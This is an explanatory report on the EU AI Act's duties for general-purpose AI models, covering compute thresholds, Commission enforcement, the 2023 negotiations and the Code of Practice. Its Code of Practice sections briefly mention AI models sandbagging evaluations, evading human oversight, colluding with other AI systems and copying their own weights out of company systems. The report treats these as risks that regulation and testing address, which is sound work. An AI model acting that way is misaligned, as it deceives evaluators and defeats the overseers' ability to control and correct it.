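# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and the delays made in the name of competitiveness

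## What the EU requires of companies that build general-purpose AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, though its parts start to apply on different dates. One part covers AI products in sensitive settings such as hiring or surgery. Another covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, translate, program and do much else. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that build these models through its AI Office.

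The rules for models bear on whether a government that is not in a military race can restrain companies that are in a commercial one. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of military power, so each has a reason to go easy on its own developers for fear of the other. The EU has much less at stake in that rivalry, which in principle leaves it freer to regulate, but most of the companies it wants to bind have their headquarters, engineers and investors elsewhere.

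The EU has some 450 million customers in one of the world's richest markets, but few frontier developers (companies working at or near the highest level of capability) of its own. When the duties for models were about to start, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a Reuters report, listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of the models in question. Only Mistral, which is French, is European. Strict rules therefore burden European industry less than the same rules would burden American industry, although Mistral's interests have mattered.

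Article 2(3) of the Act also excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army must still meet the Act's duties because of its sales to hospitals.

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. The law calls such a company a "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can also apply to a model that a company uses only in its internal processes, if those processes are essential to a service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the Union.

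### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately, and most confusion about its "delay" comes from treating them as the same thing. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes part of a system once someone adds components such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the model behind it is a general-purpose AI model.

The Act's rules for AI systems depend on how a system is used. The examples of high-risk systems on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Anyone who sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, control the quality of its data and provide for human oversight. When it drafted the law, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

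The duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself and increase with its capabilities. They hardly depend on how the model is used, because nobody can list its uses in advance. A company that trains a large model and also sells a recruitment tool built on it has separate obligations for the model and the tool, with different requirements and deadlines.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, but did not delay any of the obligations for general-purpose models.

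### What every provider owes

The Act defines a general-purpose model using terms like "significant generality", which are hard to apply to a specific model. In July 2025 the European Commission therefore issued non-binding guidance, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the working test is whether a model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

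The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

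Of the four requirements, only the training summary has to be public. The rest is documentation that a regulator or a business customer can ask for.

A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases its model under a free, open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the required summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

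A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. The Commission and the member states have approved one, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines has the same legal duties and must prove in another adequate way that it meets them.

### The extra duties for the most capable models

The Act puts the most capable models in a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are those that come with very high capabilities and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One recital (an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble) gives the example of models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

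Article 55 adds four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too great to accept. Developers find most of that detail in the Code of Practice.

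A provider does not need the Commission's approval to train or release a model, and no article limits how capable a model may be. Any delay the Act causes a developer comes from the time needed for testing and mitigation, or from the Commission stepping in afterwards.

### How a model crosses the line

Judging whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" is difficult, so Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That is a hundred times the figure in the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose.

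Anyone can estimate the number roughly. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it stores what it learns in parameters. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

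training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model's training compute is 3.6 times the upper threshold. A model trained on the same text would cross that threshold at about 110 billion parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^22 floating-point operations, just short of the lower threshold of 10^23 in the Commission's guidelines.

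The estimate is crude. It is too high for the many recent models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, unless only the active parameters are counted. It can also be too low, because the Act counts cumulative computation, which under recital 111 includes work such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. The formula omits this work unless those tokens are added.

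Article 52 requires a provider whose model meets the condition to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's actual capabilities. The Commission decides, and Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of the models in the category, a duty Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* also notes.

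The Commission can also place a model that falls below the computation threshold in the higher category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include evaluation results, the number of users and access to tools, according to the European Commission's published answers. This power matters because computation is only a proxy for capability. According to a statement that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted in 2025, many models were probably already above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation.

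Some models may escape both routes. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. The annex that guides the Commission's designations mentions biological sequences as a kind of input to consider. But the Commission can only designate a general-purpose model, and ESM3 fails the guidelines' test for one because it produces proteins, not human language. Qureshi and colleagues concede that the Act's own wording is ambiguous on this point. The guidelines favour exclusion, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

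The threshold has been in dispute. The Commission can change it alone through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold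 within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gives the threshold as 10^25 and notes that it is under review.

A higher threshold would spare smaller companies duties written for the largest ones. It would change little for the leading developers, whose models would very likely exceed any plausible new threshold too.

### The timetable for models

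Three dates govern the rules for models, and all of them fall on 2 August.

From 2 August 2025, providers had to meet the duties as soon as they released a new general-purpose model in the EU. For the first year, though, the Commission could not enforce them. It could talk to companies and answer their questions, but it could not fine them or force them to answer its own.

The Commission's powers over providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirmed that the Omnibus, then a week old, had not changed this date.

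Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers every model that made the industry famous, but it is probably less generous than it looks, because developers replace their leading models every few months and each new model falls under the rules as soon as it is released.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission's powers range from requesting documents to taking a model off the market. Before most of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the office has made clear that it prefers to start with informal technical talks.

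The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The European Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

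Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission set out the extent of that access only in July 2026, two weeks before the powers took effect, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Commission must check the experts' independence, including any contracts they have had with AI providers over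 at least the previous 12 months. Companies normally give customers and outside researchers much less access than this. The AI Office may not have enough people to make use of it, however. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

After that, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that a provider comply with the law, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on compliance oddly covers Articles 53 and 54 (the latter obliges providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it) but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. So if a company neglects its safety testing,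 the Commission cannot order it to comply under that clause. It would have to evaluate the model first and find a serious risk, or go straight to a fine, since the article on fines covers breaches of any relevant provision. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may then make legally binding.

The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and a breach looks likely at first sight. These measures include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest the rules for models come to a power to stop a release.

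### Fines

Behind all of these powers stand fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches that are intentional or negligent. The two figures meet where 3% of turnover equals €15 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

For companies with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is 15% of a year's revenue for a company with €100 million in sales. Above €500 million, the maximum is 3% of turnover. A company with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €300 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

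Under Article 101, a company that fails to answer a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The same maximum applies to breaching the duties themselves and to refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match the penalty in Article 99(5) for misleading national authorities and certification bodies, and may have come from there. The 7% of turnover in some news reports also comes from Article 99, where it is the penalty for banned practices such as social scoring.

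Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for stonewalling regulators as for breaching the rules. If the maximum for stonewalling were a third as high, a large developer could face a considerably smaller fine for it, and one with something to hide might reasonably choose to stonewall.

The Commission can set a fine below the maximum. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

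## The 2023 dispute over whether to regulate foundation models at all

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for models. It followed the EU's usual approach to product safety, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is safe for its intended purpose. This approach doesn't work for a large language model, which has no single intended purpose. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to comply with the Act, while the model's developer would have had no obligations. According to *A law for foundation models*, an essay from mid-2023, European firms could have faced fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover over training data and design choices they could not inspect.

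The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first change. It adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to shape the text. The Council's position covered general-purpose AI systems but not the models inside them. It also left the requirements to a later legal act, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022).

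The Parliament went much further. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for binding duties on "foundation models", its name for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models (GALA, 2023). Article 28b of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before releasing a model. They also had to test the model extensively, check its data sources for bias and register it in an EU database. These duties applied to all foundation models, regardless of their size or whether they were open-source.

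The article's breadth was its weak point. The mid-2023 essay, which favoured regulation, warned that uniform duties would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could easily afford to comply. It proposed binding rules only for "systemic foundation models", which the Commission would designate much as it does the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The final law's two tiers resemble this idea.

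Within weeks, European executives wrote in their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the other EU institutions that the Parliament's text would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The signatories came from companies such as the Spanish telecoms firm Cellnex and the French software firm Mirakl, according to Lincoln Daily News, but also included Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist at the American company Meta.

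### How three governments came to oppose binding rules

The Commission, the Council and the Parliament settled the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the governments. In October 2023 it proposed three tiers: transparency duties for all foundation models, more duties for "very capable" ones, and another set for widely used general-purpose systems. Models would count as very capable based on how much computation was used to train them.

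The German developer Aleph Alpha signed the European AI Forum's public reply, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories accepted tiers in principle but wanted to sort models by openness rather than computation, because they saw no link between the number of operations and a model's risk. Developers who published their model and its risk documentation would have few further duties. Developers of closed models would have to let vetted outsiders attack the model before release and accept independent audits afterwards. This would have put heavy duties on the developers of closed American models such as GPT-4.

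Aleph Alpha took a harder line in its lobbying papers, insisting that the rules cover applications but not models, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole German cabinet at a government retreat in August 2023. Its French counterpart, Mistral, opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. Cédric O, Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, ran Mistral's EU relations and pushed the French government to oppose the model rules, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Both accounts come from critics of the lobbying, but *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) also describes O as leading Mistral's effort. It adds that the German industrial groups SAP and Bosch had funded Aleph Alpha.

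The dispute became open in the second week of November. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), government representatives at a technical meeting objected to any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's team reportedly left two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, attended the meeting. He recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room, he would have put the law's chances at 10% at best.

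Days later Italy, France and Germany, the three largest EU countries, set out their alternative in a short informal document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They called it "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model. The governments suggested that it list the number of parameters, the intended uses and limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (adversarial testing). Codes of conduct would cover the rest, and a governance body "could" check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU might add them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the breaches.

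The three governments, joined by any fourth country, could have blocked the law, because a law needs the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population and these three represent about 47%.

Voss rejected the proposal within days. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. On 26 November Atomium, a European science and democracy institute, warned the three leaders in its *Letter to Mr Macron, Mrs Meloni, Mr Scholz* (2023) that if each company wrote its own rules, the patchwork would cost both regulators and companies more. The same day, AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) accused the three governments of serving "non-European interests". European industry was not united behind Mistral and Aleph Alpha. According to the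 AI4People paper, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, also wanted rules for foundation models.

### The December compromise

The Commission had already drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation models", and Meyer thought it weak compared with the Parliament's demands. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which the Spanish presidency sent to the governments on 28 November, merged the two sides' approaches. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document it. Extra duties would apply to models with systemic risk, identified by a threshold of either 10^26 operations of training computation or 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A new AI Office would supervise the providers.

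Eight days later, in the version of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the negotiators cut the computation threshold to 10^25. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this lowered the threshold from about 1.1 trillion parameters to about 110 billion. They dropped the automatic threshold for business users. They also moved the duty to evaluate models from the basic tier to the upper one and added adversarial testing there. These changes gave small developers lighter duties than the November draft had, but subjected more large models to the heavier duties.

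The drafters also changed how the Commission could move the threshold. In November the presidency wanted the Commission to use implementing acts, which give the member states a larger say, but it expected to have to concede some of these powers. The December draft instead let the Commission use delegated acts, as it still can.

The three governments had wanted codes of practice instead of binding duties. The compromise kept binding duties but made codes an optional way to meet them, which is the clearest trace of the governments' position. If no adequate code was ready in time, the Commission could write the detailed rules itself.

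The negotiators agreed on provisional terms for foundation models by early Thursday, 7 December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Disagreement over police use of AI delayed the rest of the deal. Mondaq's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) reports that they reached the overall deal in the early hours of Saturday, 9 December.

The three texts would have asked quite different things of a frontier developer:

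| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, with the same duties | All foundation models, with no tiers | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Testing and risk | Test extensively and reduce foreseeable risks | Publish a model card, which might include red-teaming results | Evaluate the model, test it adversarially, and assess and mitigate systemic risks |
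| Serious incidents | No specific duty | No specific duty | Report to the AI Office |
| Detailed rules | Mostly technical standards | Codes of conduct | Code of practice, or other adequate means |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Regulating uses or regulating models

The defenders of the joint paper had an interest in the outcome, but they also argued from principle that the Act classified AI by use and so should not regulate the underlying technology. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play in the top AI league, as reported in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same argument by analogy in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced.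 He wrote that people can write malware in the programming language C, but governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language.

This argument works well for many ordinary harms. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer's instructions and data and on how managers use the scores, and the model's developer may see none of this. Microsoft made a similar point to EU negotiators in its *Trilogue recommendations* (2023), arguing that model providers should have to address only what they can reasonably deal with during design and development.

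Campaigners replied that some risks arise before a model is used. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* argued that the original developer is the best placed, and sometimes the only one able, to address them. A company that rents a model through an online interface can't retrain it or examine its training data. If the rules cover only applications, that company bears the legal burden for faults it can't fix. Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* also objected that the three governments' plan would burden smaller businesses while letting a handful of large developers regulate themselves.

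Mensch's analogy with C also fails for severe misuse, because a capable model can give users skills they lack and C cannot. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore rules about permitted uses, so the developer's testing and safeguards matter more than any rule addressed to the user. For this kind of misuse, the case for regulating models is therefore stronger than the case for regulating only their uses. The negotiators' December draft listed offensive cyber capabilities, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy themselves among the systemic risks.

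### The national champions

The three governments were open about their commercial motive. They wrote in their joint paper that Europe needed rules under which "European players can emerge" in a global AI race. France and Germany told the other negotiators that the proposed rules would hurt companies like Mistral. Two days after the deal, Macron complained that the EU was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). The Draghi report, which made competitiveness the EU's main economic concern, came out nine months later.

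The joint paper was an odd plan for catching up with American companies, though, because it would have freed OpenAI and Google from binding model rules along with Mistral. A two-tier approach would have served European firms better, since it could bind the leaders and largely spare the followers, but the three governments explicitly opposed it. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that if rules bound only the large, mostly American providers, customers would trust the smaller European ones less. That may well be true, but it weakens the claim that binding rules are a handicap, because the rules are partly an advantage if customers trust regulated developers more.

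The complaint about burdens was fair against the Parliament's text, which put the same duties on a start-up as on Google. It was much weaker against the tiered plans under discussion from October. Mistral's only public model at the time had 7 billion parameters, far too few to place it near the systemic-risk tier.

Neither company became the rival to the American leaders that the governments had hoped for. In 2024, Aleph Alpha shifted from building its own large language models to making software that helps companies and governments use AI. Mistral kept building models, but in February 2024, less than three months after the compromise, it agreed to offer them to Microsoft's customers in exchange for computing power, according to the profile *Mistral AI*. Mensch later wrote in a Mistral AI policy paper of a "growing technological gap" that left Europe reliant on foreign companies.

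The governments had predicted that binding rules would hold European developers back. Those developers did fall behind, but the rules can hardly be the main cause, because no duty for models applied until August 2025, long after Aleph Alpha had changed course. Investors may have held back in anticipation of the rules, but Mistral's deal with Microsoft suggests that a shortage of computing power was the more pressing problem. In March 2025 Mensch called the Act "workable" and said it was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He was more worried about Europe's fragmented market and its companies' lack of ambition in adopting AI, although that July he joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause.

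## What the Code of Practice asks of the most advanced developers

The December 2023 compromise put a few short duties for the most capable models into the AI Act and left the detail to a code of practice. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has three chapters. Nine independent experts drafted the one on safety and security, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments and appendices over 40 pages. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, according to their statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

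The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model and do not address whether a model is safe enough to release. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises their measures. Under the Transparency chapter, a provider documents its model on a standard form, keeps old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, and answers requests from companies that build on the model within 14 days. Under the Copyright chapter, a provider adopts a copyright policy, obeys the files that tell crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, stays off recognised piracy sites, and gives rights holders a contact for complaints.

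### A framework within six weeks

Suppose a Californian company called Larkfield has signed the Code and realises that a model it is training will pass 10^25 operations. Under the Act, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the Code, it has four weeks from the notification to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks and decide which are acceptable. The framework must also be ready two weeks before release. Larkfield therefore has at most six weeks to adopt the framework after realising that the model will pass the threshold, and this deadline could fall months before training ends.

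The framework has to describe the levels of risk that Larkfield will recognise and the safeguards it will need at each one. It must include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached so far. It must also state whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. Larkfield sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. After releasing the model, the company reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

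Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for systemic risk inside the company. Larkfield can satisfy it by having a board committee oversee that risk and by putting an executive who does not also run research or products in charge of monitoring it. The separation is meant to keep pressure to release a model from discouraging that executive from reporting bad news.

### Four risks that nobody may skip

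Larkfield must examine four "specified systemic risks", whatever it thinks of its own model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
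- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Larkfield must also look for other risks itself. The appendix suggests areas to consider, including public mental health, privacy, economic security and concentration of power. The appendix also lists 14 capabilities and 10 tendencies that could create a systemic risk, such as the ability to evade human oversight or a tendency to collude with other AI systems. For each risk it identifies, Larkfield writes scenarios describing how the harm might occur.

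A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This test comes from the Act itself, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to it in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They point out that in finance, a systemic risk is one that spreads through connections between institutions and brings down the whole system, and the sophistication of any single part matters less. Suppose hundreds of employers use recruitment tools built on Larkfield's model, and the tools all mark down the same group of applicants. The harm would be widespread, but a much weaker model could cause it too. Larkfield could therefore argue that the risk falls outside the chapter, even though the appendix lists non-discrimination among its examples of what to consider.

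### Measuring the danger

Larkfield now has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It begins with information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records, expert interviews and the capabilities of other models on sale. Then it tests its model using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".

Careless testing makes a model look safer than it is, so an appendix to the Code sets detailed rules for evaluations. Larkfield has to push the model at least as hard as the attackers it worries about would, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. Its testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals hide what a model knows. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate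 for most tests.

The company uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code lets it give the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or only in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

### The decision to proceed

Commitment 4 is the closest the Code comes to making developers stop work on a model. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". In principle, this could stop a training run or keep a model out of the company's own laboratories, as well as prevent its release. If Larkfield finds the risks unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it as necessary. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

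Larkfield itself makes the determination in the quoted clause, using criteria it wrote. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. The Code does not fix where any tier begins or how wide the margin should be.

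Suppose Larkfield tests its model on 100 hacking tasks and decides that a model able to solve 50 of them belongs in a tier that needs stronger safeguards. It subtracts a margin of 10, so the stronger safeguards start at 40. A competitor uses the same tasks and margin but sets its threshold at 80, so its stronger safeguards start at 70. Each company then trains a model that solves 55. Larkfield has to strengthen its safeguards before release and the competitor doesn't, although the two models are equally dangerous by this test. Both companies may be complying with the Code. The AI Office could object that the competitor has not justified its threshold, but it would have no agreed standard to cite.

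Criteria that a company sets for itself still have some use. Larkfield must write them down and give them to the AI Office before release, which makes it awkward to loosen them once the results are in. It can revise the framework, but each revision needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, so there would be a record if it changed its criteria under competitive pressure.

### Safeguards and security

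If the model exceeds the threshold, Larkfield must add safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The chapter's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted customers access first, but Larkfield may choose others.

Commitment 6 concerns model theft. Larkfield sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and capable criminals. The glossary describes the criminals as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months, with up to €1 million and hacking infrastructure already in place. Insiders include AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company's systems. Foreign governments are not named, and are covered only if Larkfield counts them among the "other expected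 threat actors". This is a surprisingly light requirement, since stealing a model would save a rival the whole cost of training one.

The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks and a review, at least every six months, of who has access. Larkfield may replace most of them with alternatives that achieve the same objective.

### Outside testers, and when a company can do without them

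Besides running its own tests, Larkfield must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, and must give them adequate access, information and time.

The requirement for outside evaluation has two exceptions. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it starts looking early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none that are suitable. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already dealt with.

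To use this second exception, Larkfield needs a "safe reference model" that was either on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or has gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. Larkfield must know the reference model's design and safeguards well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. It must raise no materially different scenario of harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk.

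The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, because testing it from scratch would take up scarce evaluators' time for little gain. The exemption cannot cover a new flagship model that is clearly more capable than the last one, but it lets a company treat a model from before July 2025 as safe even if no outsider evaluated it.

Small capability increases could also add up. Signatories may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk, and the text does not clearly prevent a model that used the exemption from serving as the reference for the next one. If each of eight successive models scored 3% higher than the one before, the eighth would score about 27% higher than the original reference model (1.03^8 ≈ 1.27), and none of the eight would have had an outside evaluation. The AI Office would have good grounds to object,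 since the drafters ask for an interpretation focused on reducing systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the pattern.

If the reference model turns out not to be safe, Larkfield has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. That is a long time in this industry, and the exempted model can stay on the market in the meantime.

### The Model Report

By the day of release, Larkfield must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to proceed. It must contain the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It must also include any reports from outside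 evaluators and describe how Larkfield plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Larkfield must also disclose developments that affect risk more broadly, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Companies treat such developments as trade secrets, so a regulator would otherwise learn about them late or never. The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk and can remove sensitive commercial information.

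Larkfield does not need approval of the report before it releases the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt stress in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act relies on companies to judge their own compliance before release. The Code allows Larkfield to send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and receives a short interim version. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before any official reads the test results.

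### After release

Larkfield has to keep watching how people use the model. It must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the ground rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The "similarly safe" exemption also removes the duty to give evaluators access.

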